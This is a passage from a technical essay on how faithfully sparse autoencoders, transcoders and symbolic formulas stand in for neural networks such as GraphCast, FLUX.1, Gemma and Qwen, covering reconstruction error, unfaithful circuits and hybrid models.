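and that a never exceeds 2 in real weather. Pushing a up to 8 raises the wind by 3, so a steers the forecast. In every ordinary forecast, though, a contributes nothing. Strong pushes carry this risk because they can switch on parts of the network that ordinary inputs leave idle. The vortices that Fear and colleagues forced into flows far from forming them are open to this doubt. The gentlest edits to Ida, which changed the cyclone feature by 5%, are much less so, since they stay close to values that the feature takes anyway.

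Even if the network does rely on the direction, it may rely on others as well. Suppose now that a and b both equal 1 for a particular storm, and compare two networks:

- Shared: wind = 0.2a + 0.8b
- Exclusive: wind = a^0.2

Both networks predict a wind of 1. Strengthening *a* by 10% raises the wind by 2.0% in the shared network and by 1.9% in the exclusive one. Halving *a* lowers the wind to 0.90 in the shared network and 0.87 in the exclusive one. The two steering curves would be hard to tell apart, but removing *a* leaves 80% of the wind in the shared network and none in the exclusive one.

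MacMillan and Ouellette suppressed feature 3243 by at most half. Their small edits are good evidence that GraphCast's forecasts of Hurricane Ida depend on that feature's direction at layer 8, but they don't show how much of the hurricane GraphCast would still predict without it.

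## What can the reconstruction error hide?

If v is the activation vector that a sparse autoencoder receives and v̂ is the copy, then

v = v̂ + (v − v̂)

where the second part is the reconstruction error. When MacMillan and Ouellette strengthened the cyclone feature in GraphCast, they changed v̂ and added the error back untouched, so that imperfect copying would not disturb the forecast. This is common practice in work on language models too.

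Adding the reconstruction error back after an edit cancels the contribution of every feature except the edited one, because each appears once in the edited reconstruction and once, subtracted, in the error. The result is the original vector plus a change along the edited feature's direction. The edited forecast would therefore be the same even if the directions of the other 4,095 features were meaningless.

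Adding the error back lets a researcher attribute a weaker hurricane to the edit rather than to an inaccurate reconstruction. But layer 9 then receives both the reconstruction and the error, while a person reading the dictionary's features sees only the reconstruction, so the error can carry information that nobody reads. A bottleneck rules this out by design. To rule it out here, a researcher has to drop the error, and the forecast then comes from a hybrid of GraphCast and the dictionary.

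Keeping the error also means that comparing outputs can't test the dictionary. If a dictionary has no features, the copy is zero and the error is all of v, so the network's outputs still match the original's exactly. Matching outputs are evidence for a surrogate only when the error terms are removed.

### How a small error can matter

Suppose a layer's activations vary along two directions, with a variance of 99 along the first and 1 along the second, and the network's output depends only on the second. A surrogate that copies the first direction exactly and replaces the second with its average explains 99% of the variance in the activations. But if the surrogate's output replaces the activations and the reconstruction error isn't added back, the network produces the same output for every input, so the surrogate explains none of the variation in the network's output.

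Adding the error back makes the output perfect again, but the error then carries all of the information that determines the output. Steering the surrogate's one feature has no effect, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use this layer. A surrogate that copies only the second direction explains 1% of the variance but reproduces the output exactly.

Real layers are unlikely to be this extreme. But the standard training objective for an autoencoder does not account for which directions later layers use, so it does not prevent the mistake. Rare phenomena are especially easy to miss. About one in 10,000 of GraphCast's nodes is a cyclone node. If the vectors at those nodes vary about as much as vectors elsewhere, a dictionary could miss everything about cyclones and its unexplained variance would rise by only 0.01 percentage points. The GraphCast dictionary has a cyclone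 feature, so it did not miss them, but its average fit could not have shown whether it had.

The encoder keeps only the 32 strongest features at each node, so it can also move a variable into the error. If the cyclone feature ranks 33rd at some node, its strength is recorded as zero and its contribution goes into the error. Steering multiplies the recorded strength by 1.1 or 0.5, so it has no effect at this node, even though the vector still points partly along the cyclone direction.

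MacMillan and Ouellette trained dictionaries that keep between 16 and 256 features per node, and the error fell roughly as a power law in the number kept. For the sparsest dictionaries, enlarging the total from 2,048 features to 16,384 made no measurable difference, perhaps because many of the features never became active. Reducing the error therefore makes the result harder to read, since a list of 256 feature strengths is not much simpler than a node's 512 original activations.

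### What the error contains

An unread channel would matter less if the error were random noise. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested whether it is in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, using 329 dictionaries for three language models from Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 families. They collected about 247,000 activation vectors, fitted a linear map from activation to error on 150,000 of them, and tested it on the rest.

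The map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the dictionary. If the error were noise unrelated to the activation, that figure would be near zero. A missing feature does produce predictable error, because when the dictionary has no feature for a direction, the error contains the activation's whole component along it, which is a linear function of the activation. So a good part of the error looks like features that the dictionary hasn't learned.

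Another possible source is shrinkage, since many autoencoders return copies that are slightly too short. Engels and colleagues found that the copies from Google's dictionaries were about 10% shorter than the originals. If shrinkage were the only source, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity of 1, but the measured similarity was about 0.5.

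Even mild shrinkage can spoil an experiment that deletes a feature. Suppose a variable has a true strength of 10, where the feature captures 9 and the error contains the other 1. Setting the feature to zero leaves a strength of 1 in the network. If later layers respond the same way to any strength above 0.5, the deletion has no effect, and the network appears not to use the variable.

The rest of the error, the nonlinear part that the linear map cannot predict, is harder to reduce. In one middle layer of each Gemma model, it stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew by orders of magnitude with the same number of active features, while the linear part shrank. In other layers the nonlinear part fell somewhat, though there were fewer dictionaries to compare. A slower method of choosing features cut the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but barely changed the nonlinear part. Large and small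 dictionaries also did badly on mostly the same tokens.

Engels and colleagues infer that the nonlinear part of the error contains fewer unlearned features than the linear part. To test this, they trained a new dictionary on each part of one dictionary's error. The new dictionaries left 59% of the nonlinear part and 54% of the linear part unexplained. The gap is small, and over half of each part remained unexplained, so the contrast between them is weaker than the inference suggests.

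Larger dictionaries may never capture the nonlinear part of the error, but the language model uses that part, whatever it contains. When Engels and colleagues added back only the linear part or only the nonlinear part, each repaired the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size.

Earlier in 2024, Wes Gurnee reported in *SAE Reconstruction Errors Are (Empirically) Pathological* that replacing an activation with its reconstruction hurt a language model more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. Engels and colleagues recount that this gap disappeared in follow-up work by Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel, and by Daniel Lee and Heimersheim, when the control instead moved the activation along the difference between two real activations.

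The likely reason is that real activations vary very little along many of a layer's thousands of directions, so a random push goes mostly along directions that later layers don't need to respond to. The follow-ups therefore remove the suspicion that reconstruction errors are unusually harmful, but they don't show that the errors are harmless. An error that does about as much damage as a real difference between activations probably lies along directions that later layers use.

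### Replacing many layers without the error

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) fitted transcoders to the first 16 blocks of FLUX.1 schnell, an image generator that turns a written prompt into a picture by starting from noise and cleaning it up in four steps. Besides attention, which moves information between positions, each block has one ordinary layer for the image and one for the text, so there are 32 transcoders. Individually, they leave 4% to 30% of the variance unexplained in the image layers and only 0.1% to 1.1% in the text layers.

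Mazur and colleagues then generated images from 512 prompts with all 32 transcoders in place and no error terms. They compared the outputs with the original network's just before the final conversion into pixels. In another test, they kept the error terms and used the transcoders at only one of the four steps.

| Error terms | Steps with replacement | Mean cosine similarity | Mean squared error |
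|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | First | 0.9854 | 0.025 |
| Kept | Second | 0.9982 | 0.0031 |
| Kept | Third | 0.9997 | 0.00054 |
| Kept | Fourth | 1.0000 | 0.000079 |
| Dropped | All four | 0.7839 | 0.4786 |

The error terms guarantee that the first four rows are close to perfect, and the small differences come from rounding in the computer's arithmetic. Only the last row measures the transcoders. At a cosine similarity of 0.78, about 39% of one output's squared length is perpendicular to the other output. The pictures keep the composition and style of the originals and differ mainly in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

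Mazur and colleagues consider this faithful enough for tracing how features influence one another. That claim is hard to judge without a baseline, such as the similarity between two pictures the original network makes from the same prompt and different noise. The test is also easier to pass than it sounds, because attention and the other 41 blocks ran in their original form and may have corrected some of the error.

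The reconstruction error also appears when Mazur and colleagues trace what activates a given feature. Earlier features account for 46% of the total influence on image features and 84% on text features. For image features, the network's inputs account for another 12% and error terms for 30%, and the rest is lost in simplifying the result. The 30% overstates the reconstruction error because it includes influences that the search did not follow further back, but much of what activates an image feature still has no label.

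Reports of high fidelity can be ambiguous on this point. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen-3 language models with versions built from transcoders. Each model and its transcoder version chose the same next token on 97.3% to 98.7% of 150 prompts. Mao and colleagues take this to rule out poor transcoders as the reason they found no circuit for extracting facts in the smallest model.

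But their tracing method adds an error term for each input, and it is unclear from their description whether the fidelity test included those terms. If it did, the agreement would follow from the algebra alone, and poor transcoders could still be the reason for the missing circuit.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) built the most complete set of sparse replacements in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. The set covers attention as well as ordinary layers throughout a 15-layer network from the Leela Chess Zero project. However, they measured the fit of each replacement separately and report no run with all of them in place.

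Their two measures of fit give rather different impressions. For every replacement, the error's length is below 30% of the output's length, but explained variance is only guaranteed to exceed 60%. Both can be true because much of a layer's output may be the same for every position on the board. An error with 30% of the output's length has 9% of its squared length. If a constant makes up three-quarters of the output's squared length, that 9% equals 36% of the part that varies.

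Lin and colleagues also steered features in the original network, with the error still in place. In one test position, White can checkmate with a queen move that depends on a bishop's support. The network gave this move a probability of 28.75%. Cutting the connections through which three features carry the bishop's influence to the target square lowered that probability only to 23.35%.

Lin and colleagues suggest that similar features in several layers each carry part of the bishop's influence. The uninterpreted reconstruction error could also carry some of it, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. Subtracting twice the features' usual contributions did lower the probability to 0.7%, but this leaves each feature at minus its normal strength, so the drop is weak evidence of how much the network normally relies on them.

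### When a worse copy makes a better replacement

The example with two directions implies that a surrogate can copy a layer badly and still replace it well. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found a milder version of this in language models. They scored each surrogate by the share of variance in the layer's output that it leaves unexplained, and by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of the original and replacement models.

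Shabalin and Piotrowski's alternative to a transcoder uses the layer's own units. For each token, it keeps the most active ones, typically around 50, and sets the rest to zero. On Google's Gemma 3 4B, this did badly on both measures. The unexplained share was above 1, which is worse than always returning the average output. They then trained a linear map to correct the pruned layer's output.

With this correction, the divergence in predictions fell below that of transcoders, but the unexplained variance remained substantially higher. Adding more correction terms made the copy more accurate but did not improve the predictions. The advantage over transcoders in predictions held across several models. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders capture is irrelevant to the model's behaviour.

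The comparison slightly favors the linear map, because it was also trained to reduce the divergence in predictions. A standard transcoder is trained only to match the layer's output, so it might catch up with the same extra training. That would change the ranking of the two methods, but explained variance would still not be a guide to which surrogate replaces a layer better.

The replacement score, the share of influence on the output that passes through features rather than error terms, gives yet another ranking. With 10 to 100 active features, Google's transcoders score higher than the pruned units, but transcoders that keep a fixed number of features do not.

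These results also limit how far we can apply Engels and colleagues' finding that each part of the error matters in proportion to its size. They compared parts of the error from dictionaries trained to copy activations. The linear map, however, learned partly from the model's final predictions, so it could preserve what later layers use and copy the rest less accurately. Size is probably a fair guide to damage only when training has not favoured some directions in this way.

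### Errors over a ten-day forecast

Because GraphCast runs on its own forecasts, reconstruction errors can build up just as edits can. Suppose that replacing GraphCast's activations with the dictionary's copies adds an error of at most e to each six-hour forecast, and that each step multiplies any existing error by at most 1.1. The error Eₙ after n steps then obeys

Eₙ₊₁ ≤ 1.1Eₙ + e

and after 40 steps, or ten days,

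E₄₀ ≤ e(1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1³⁹) = e(1.1⁴⁰ − 1)/0.1 ≈ 443e.

This is a worst case, in which every new error points the same way as the old ones and grows at the maximum rate. If the errors were unrelated but still grew by 10% per step, their typical total would be about 99e. If each step instead shrank existing errors by 10%, the worst-case bound would be about 10e. The fit on a single step is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of a ten-day forecast unless one also knows how much the network amplifies or shrinks small disturbances.

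The FLUX.1 results give a rough idea of such growth in a real network. In the runs that kept the error terms, making the replacement one step earlier multiplied the final squared error by about 6 to 8, or the error itself by about 2.4 to 2.8. These factors don't carry over to GraphCast, because the initial rounding errors may differ from step to step and cleaning up an image is very different from forecasting weather. Still, they show that a factor of 1.1 is not especially pessimistic.

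MacMillan and Ouellette don't report any GraphCast forecast made from the dictionary's reconstructions alone, for either one step or 40, so we don't know how much of GraphCast's skill depends on the 4,096 features and how much depends on the error.

Drift from GraphCast's forecast would be a poor measure of this, because weather amplifies small differences. Even a hybrid with an excellent dictionary might diverge from GraphCast within ten days and still forecast the real weather about as well. The usual accuracy scores, on the other hand, could make a poor hybrid look accurate. GraphCast predicts only changes to the current weather, so a hybrid that predicted no change would still look fairly accurate six hours ahead. A fair score would cover only the predicted change, with a separate figure for the nodes inside cyclones.

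## Can a replacement give the same outputs by a different mechanism?

With enough features, a surrogate's reconstruction error might disappear on every example tried, but the surrogate could still compute its outputs differently from the network. Many sorting algorithms, for instance, return the same sorted list. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, uses this comparison to explain a risk that came with transcoders. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder is meant to describe how a layer turns inputs into outputs, and that description can be false even if every output is right.

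In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use cross-layer transcoders to study Anthropic's language models. They concede that a transcoder with zero error on its training data might still have learned a fundamentally different function from the model's.

### A memorised data point

Olah's example is a layer that returns the absolute value of each of its inputs. Two ReLU units per input are enough:

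|xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

He trained transcoders to imitate this layer on artificial data in which each input was either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. They learned almost exactly the layer's own units. He then made 5% of the training data copies of a single point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder learned an extra feature, absent from the layer, that responds to p as a whole and adds p to the output. Its features for the first three inputs also changed so that they did not activate at p.

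According to Olah, such a feature needs two conditions: a repeated point in the training data and a penalty that rewards sparse activations. The layer's own method uses three active units at p, whereas a feature for p produces the same output by itself, so the penalty favors memorisation. When he varied both conditions, the amount of memorisation depended on their product.

A smaller case makes it easy to check that the training error can be exactly zero. Take a layer with three inputs and seven training points. One is p = (1, 1, 1). At each of the other six, one input is 1 or −1 and the rest are 0. A transcoder could fit these points with seven features:

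- ReLU(p·x − 2), which adds p to the output, where p·x is the sum of the three inputs.
- ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − x₃ − 1), which adds its strength to the first output, and two features like it for the second and third outputs.
- ReLU(−x₁), which also adds to the first output, and two features like it for the others.

On every training point, exactly one transcoder feature is active, with strength 1, and the output is correct. If the first input at p is lowered from 1 to 0.9, the layer returns (0.9, 1, 1). In the transcoder, the inputs now add up to 2.9, so the feature for p has strength 0.9. The other features stay inactive, and the output is (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The difference is larger at (1, 1, 0), where the layer returns (1, 1, 0) and the transcoder returns (0, 0, 0).

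Simplified models in other studies also made errors on new data, but here the features are misleading at a familiar point, p, where they wrongly imply that the second output depends on the first input. Someone who used them to decide which variables the layer uses for each output would get the wrong answer, and no reconstruction error would reveal the mistake.

### Comparing responses as well as outputs

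A function's Jacobian is the table of how strongly each output responds to a small change in each input. At p, the two Jacobians look quite different:

| | Layer: x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Transcoder: x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First output | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second output | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Third output | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Olah suggests training the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian as well as its output. The extra loss is the sum of the squared differences between the two tables, which is 6 in this case. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, each table would have 262,144 entries for every training example. A cheaper method is to pick a random direction v, work out how each function's output responds when the input moves along v, and penalise the squared difference between the two responses:

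‖J_layer v − J_transcoder v‖²

On average over random directions, this gives the same result as the full tables, up to a constant factor. In the small example, let each component of v be 1 or −1 at random. The squared difference is 12 in the two of eight cases where all three signs agree, and 4 in the other six. The average is (2 × 12 + 6 × 4)/8 = 6.

In Olah's toy problem, this extra loss eliminated the feature for p, but the features for the first three inputs remained slightly distorted. He doesn't expect, or even want, a perfect match in real networks. If a network spreads one feature over ten units that also represent other things, its Jacobian will contain one strong response for that feature and nine weak ones that are side effects of sharing units. A transcoder that copied the weak responses would be harder to interpret and no more informative.

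Training could also exploit a weakness in some sparsity penalties. A feature with large weights and a very negative bias is barely active, so these penalties hardly affect it, but it can still change the Jacobian a lot. Olah describes all of this as preliminary and has low confidence in it, and he tested it only on the toy problem.

Shabalin and Piotrowski have since compared Jacobians in real language models. For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the layer's Jacobian and the transcoder's was about 0.3, which is not directly comparable with the 0.58 similarity between the two tables above. A transcoder has only about 50 features active at a time, so it cannot reproduce all the responses of a layer with thousands of inputs, and its similarity cannot reach 1. A fairer baseline is an equal number of the layer's own most active units, which scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the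 transcoder in late layers. An equally sparse description can therefore capture more of the layer's responses than the transcoder does.

Nearly all the agreement came from the minority of transcoder features that closely match a single unit of the original layer. The remaining features together had a similarity of only about 0.05.

Matching Jacobians also works only if one compares the right parts of the network. The two graph networks discussed earlier both predict gravity perfectly, one by sending forces and the other by sending accelerations. Because they make the same predictions for every input, their overall Jacobians are identical, and only the Jacobians of their node models differ.

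### Two steps rewritten as one

A cross-layer transcoder can hide a network's intermediate steps, because its features can write directly to the outputs of later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this on a network whose mechanism the researchers set by hand. Its four inputs a, b, c and d are each 1 or −1, standing for true and false. The network checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer computes

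e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

and the second combines these four numbers:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, then e and g are 1, f and h are 0, and i is 1. If only one pair differs, the sum inside the last ReLU is 0, and so is i.

With a strong enough sparsity penalty, a cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer, trained on all 16 possible inputs, reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly but never activated a second-layer feature. Eight first-layer features formed a lookup table. Four each activated on one of the input combinations where i is 1, and the other four detected that one of the pairs was equal. A standard transcoder, whose features write only to their own layer, was just as accurate but kept both steps. Its second-layer features took e, f, g and h as inputs.

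The rewrite can be better than a table of 16 answers. Consider this one-step formula:

i = ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) + ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3) + ReLU(b − a + c − d − 3) + ReLU(b − a − c + d − 3)

The one-step version gives the same outputs as the two-layer network on all 16 inputs, and also whenever the inputs are fractions between −1 and 1, but its mechanism is different. In the example with i = 1, setting e to 0 between the layers changes i to 0 in the original network. In the one-step version, i stays at 1 because nothing reads e. A researcher looking at the one-step version would wrongly conclude that the original network does not use e.

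In an online discussion of the work, one reader suggested testing inputs other than 1 and −1, and cared about unfaithful circuits only if they gave wrong predictions on new data. One of the researchers replied that two circuits can agree even on new data and still work differently, just as one can multiply by repeated addition or by the method taught in school. The one-step formula supports this reply, since testing it on fractions between −1 and 1 would not reveal the different mechanism. The trained transcoder may do worse on such inputs, but testing outputs alone would not reliably detect the missing step.

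Another reader thought a faithful one-layer transcoder was possible for this task and asked whether the lost step mattered. The researcher answered that the real circuit has two steps and that a transcoder is supposed to show how the network solved the task. The reader's question is reasonable if the goal is only to predict the outputs, but for causal use the intermediate variable is what matters.

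The researchers blame the sparsity penalty, which increases little or not at all when an already active first-layer feature writes to more layers. One common penalty depends on the length of all the feature's output vectors joined end to end. Writing equally strongly to 16 layers instead of one multiplies this length by only √16, or 4, so it can add much less to the penalty than activating a separate feature in each layer.

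### Skipped steps in language models

Evidence that this happens in real language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, the researchers' cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while standard transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers in all layers. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the cross-layer transcoder's contribution to the top prediction came from the first two layers, while in standard transcoders it built up steadily across layers. The Gemma comparison is weaker because the two kinds of transcoder came from different teams.

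The researchers also studied how Gemma completes a well-known software licence, where it predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". Standard transcoders contained features that respond to lists of present-tense verbs. These features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to these features and made the prediction look like pure memorisation.

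This is good evidence that the cross-layer transcoder left out a direction that can influence the output. It doesn't establish which account of the original prediction is right, because nobody knows Gemma's mechanism. The researchers accept that the model might look up the licence text, in which case the standard transcoders could be showing a step that the model doesn't perform.

Ameisen and colleagues had already found a possible case of a replacement using a different mechanism in their own work. When a prompt pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then gives Copenhagen, standard transcoders show features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other over several layers, but the cross-layer transcoder doesn't. It merges near-copies of a feature that appear in successive layers. They regard the shorter explanations that result as one of its main advantages, but the merging can also remove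 a real step.

They also tested a replacement that reproduced every activation and output of the original on a given prompt, which they built by adding error terms and holding the attention patterns fixed. When they perturbed features in both models, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, and the mismatch grew over subsequent layers. Some of the mismatch in size probably comes from holding the model's normalisation fixed, but even a replacement that agrees exactly on an input can respond differently to an edit.

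### Limits on how far a transcoder can diverge

Olah gives one reason for optimism. A standard transcoder replaces only one nonlinear step at a time and has to match the network's actual activations after each one. If two sorting programs had to have the same contents in memory after every operation, they would probably have to be the same program.

Ameisen and colleagues similarly hope that matching each layer's output will keep a cross-layer transcoder close to the original mechanism. This may not be enough, because the transcoder in the Boolean example matched both layers' outputs but computed the second directly from the inputs. Matching intermediate results restricts the mechanism much more when each result must also be computed from the previous one.

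A language model with a known sparse mechanism offers a more direct test. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small model on children's stories. Each of its ordinary layers has 8,192 units, but only the eight most active can contribute to the output for any given word or word fragment. The output is therefore a sum of up to eight known directions, which they call value vectors. They fitted a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder to one layer, giving both the right number of features and the right number of active features. For each true vector, they found the most similar learned one and averaged the cosine similarities:

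| | Transcoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised squared error | 0.010 | 0.038 |
| Similarity to true value vectors | 0.709 | 0.465 |
| Similarity to true input vectors | 0.564 | not applicable |

The input vectors determine which patterns activate each unit. An autoencoder uses only the layer's output, so it has no features to compare with the input vectors. The transcoder's advantage persisted in every variation tested, including allowing 4 or 16 active features instead of 8. If the learned vectors pointed in random directions, their best matches would have an average similarity of only about 0.24, so both methods recovered some real structure, and the transcoder recovered more of it.

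The transcoder didn't recover the whole mechanism, even though it had the same form as the layer and could in principle have copied it exactly. Its error fell to about 1%, but the average similarities of 0.709 and 0.564 correspond to angles of about 45 and 56 degrees. These averages may slightly understate the similarity for the units that contribute most to the output, because they count every unit equally, including those that almost never fire.

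Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar gap when they trained ordinary layers to imitate a layer of Gemma 3 4B. A copy with the same design and the same number of units (10,240) explained 97.7% of the variance, but only 72.6% of the original units had a close match in the copy. A copy with 1,280 units still explained about 85% of the variance, but fewer than 1% of the original units had a close match. As the copies got narrower, the match between mechanisms declined much faster than the match between outputs.

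Training the same transcoder twice also indicates how much the features can differ between replacements that fit a layer well. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Of the roughly one million features in each dictionary, only about 22,000 had a close match in the other run, and around half of these corresponded to single units in the original layer. The features that don't recur may still be useful descriptions, but it's hard to argue that any one set of them is the layer's mechanism.

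The evidence is stronger for the features that match real units. Shabalin and Piotrowski removed the contributions of such features in a layer of Llama 3.1 8B that helps with addition, and accuracy fell from 94.3% to 30.6%. Removing other features that write to the same part of the activations had no strong effect.

Another approach is to take apart the network's own weights instead of fitting a new function. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weight matrices of a four-layer language model into simple pieces that, together with a remainder, add up to the original weights. In Olah's layer, which handles each input separately, a piece that read the sum of three inputs would need other pieces to cancel it so that the total still matched the original weights. A transcoder's weights don't have to add up to the original ones.

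Bushnaq and colleagues discourage this kind of cancellation by training the pieces so that the output should survive the removal of any combination of those judged unimportant for a given input. They regard good reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient for mechanistic faithfulness. Their own decomposition only partly withstands such removals. When they searched for the most damaging combination, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25.3 after 160, by which point the model's predictions had essentially collapsed. They doubt that complete resistance to such a search would be desirable.

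### Near-repeated states in simulations

Applying the memorisation result to physics is an inference, since Olah repeated one exact point in artificial data. But physics simulations often contain states that nearly repeat. The flow past a cylinder, for example, repeats a cycle of about two dozen frames. A sparse transcoder trained on this flow could learn a feature for one stage of the cycle and output that stage's whole velocity pattern, even if the network computes those velocities separately.

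The repeats wouldn't have to be exact. In the three-input example, suppose each input varies independently around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The feature for p then has an average squared error of 6 × 0.05² = 0.015, where 6 is the squared difference between the two Jacobians. This is about 0.5% of the output's squared length. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the error would be about 8%. A false mechanism is therefore harder to notice when the data vary less.

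Some physics networks are probably more exposed to this problem than others. Particle simulations that start from random positions seldom return to the same state. The global weather never repeats exactly, but a transcoder for GraphCast would process one node at a time, and conditions at a single location recur more often. The sparse autoencoders already fitted to GraphCast are less exposed because they don't imitate a layer's computation.

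The Boolean result suggests a different problem for networks with many layers. Beylich and colleagues found that small-scale winds and pressures in weather models come closer to physical balance from layer to layer. A cross-layer transcoder might replace this gradual adjustment with a direct link from the early layers to the balanced result. The transcoder would then give the right winds and pressures but hide the network's intermediate states.

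Physicists can often generate new training states instead of relying on a fixed collection. They could make it harder for the transcoder to rely on memorised patterns by independently varying quantities that usually change together. This is easier for masses and starting positions than for wind and pressure, which physical laws tie together. Varying wind and pressure independently would produce weather unlike anything in the network's training data, and physicists might learn little from the network's response about how it makes ordinary forecasts.

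## Does running the surrogate in place of the original component secure the guarantee?

A researcher can remove the reconstruction error by running the surrogate in place of the original component. In SymTorch, the software by Tan and colleagues, switching a component to its formulas drops the component's weights, and every later prediction comes from the formulas and the rest of the network. Nothing in that component is left unexplained, because the formulas have replaced it.

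Running the surrogate in place of the original component creates a hybrid model, and any guarantee applies only to that hybrid. Suppose a researcher takes a standard graph network with 100-component messages, replaces its edge model with two force formulas, and sets the other 98 components to zero. In the new network, particles affect one another only through the two formulas, whatever the input. The original network may still have sent the neighbours' velocities in the components the researcher removed, and the hybrid's guarantee doesn't exclude that possibility. Equal accuracy wouldn't exclude it either, since standard and bottlenecked networks predict about equally well with very different messages.

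A guarantee about the hybrid is enough for a forecaster who is willing to use it, but a physicist who wants to know how an existing network works still needs evidence connecting that network to the hybrid.

### A formula for chaotic motion

The Lorenz system is a simplified model of convection with three changing quantities:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)
dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y
dz/dt = xy − 2.7z

The system is chaotic, so small differences between two runs grow quickly. Tan and colleagues simulated one long run, mixed the system's three quantities into ten with a random linear map, and trained a network to predict how fast the ten numbers change. A linear encoder reduces the ten numbers to three, a small ReLU network computes the rates of change of those three, and a linear decoder converts these rates into predictions for the original ten.

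They then replaced the small ReLU network with three formulas. In a further step they held the formulas fixed and retrained the encoder, which also determines the decoder. They trained on the first half of the run and tested on the second:

| Version | Mean squared test error |
|---|---|
| Original network | 8.18 |
| Formulas | 15.65 |
| Formulas, encoder retrained | 12.66 |

The formulas nearly double the error, but all three errors are tiny compared with the variance of the targets, about 8,631. Taking square roots gives typical errors of 4.0 for the formulas and 2.9 for the network, so the typical disagreement between them is at most 6.9, or about 7% of the targets' standard deviation. On this run, the formulas describe the network's outputs well.

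On 200 new runs from random starting points, both hybrids predicted much better than the network. Tan and colleagues suggest that the network overfitted the single run and learned piecewise rules that don't apply to other runs. If so, the formulas describe dynamics that the network failed to learn, much as the dark matter formula did on dense halos.

The formulas aren't the true law either. Tan and colleagues attribute the difference to the encoder's arbitrary coordinates and the network's imperfect approximation of the dynamics. Coordinates can't explain all of it, because two of the fitted formulas contain products of three variables. The Lorenz equations contain products of at most two, and a linear change of coordinates can't create products of three. Part of the difference must therefore come from errors in the network or the formula search.

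This hybrid does have an exclusive channel, since everything passes through three numbers, but it inherited that channel from the original network. Tan and colleagues gave the network a three-dimensional latent space (the space of the encoder's outputs) and no way around it. They credit this design for the readable result, because a linear encoder and decoder are too inflexible to compute the dynamics themselves. The formulas only made the computation inside the channel readable.

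### The way round a replaced layer

Most large networks have no such channel. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to its input:

x_new = x + layer(x)

A skip connection carries x past the layer, so replacing the layer with a formula gives x + formula(x). Even if the formula depends only on air pressure, all of x still reaches the later layers, which can compute the wind from it without using the formula. To make the formula the only channel, a researcher would have to pass on formula(x) alone, and most trained networks would then stop working.

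In GraphCast, making one feature the only carrier of information about a cyclone would mean blocking the connection vectors, the copy of the current weather, and the rest of the node vectors.

Tan and colleagues also replaced layers in a language model, to make it faster, and their results show how much a skip connection can hide. The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, has 1.5 billion weights and 28 feed-forward layers, each of which takes in 1,536 activations, expands them to 8,960 and returns 1,536. A formula search can't handle that many variables, so they used principal components to compress each layer's inputs to 32 numbers and its outputs to eight, then fitted eight formulas per layer.

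They measured prediction error by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model gives to the correct next token. A model that chose evenly among ten tokens would have a perplexity of 10. The original model scores 10.79. For comparison, they also tested a version that kept the original layers but compressed their inputs and outputs in the same way, and a version with the layers removed. The table shows how much each change raised perplexity on test text.

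| Layers changed | Formulas | Compression alone | Layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.451 | 0.565 |
| 2 | 0.973 | 1.004 | 1.289 |
| 3 | 1.651 | 1.653 | 2.249 |
| 4 | 2.547 | 2.955 | 3.815 |
| 7 | 6.375 | 10.059 | 9.262 |
| 10 | 19.723 | 58.727 | 40.816 |

Removing one layer raises perplexity by only 0.565, because the skip connection carries everything else past the gap and the rest of the model still works. With the eight formulas in the layer's place, the increase is 0.444, so they recover only about a fifth of what the layer contributed. Judged only by the hybrid's perplexity, which is just 4% above the original's, the formulas would seem to have captured the layer almost completely.

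Tan and colleagues write that the formulas and compression alone reduce performance by nearly the same amount at most settings, but also that the formulas clearly do better, especially when they replace many layers. Their figures support the first claim for up to three replaced layers and the second for four or more. With one layer replaced, compression alone accounts for the whole loss. With seven, compression alone does more damage than removing the layers, and the formulas do much less.

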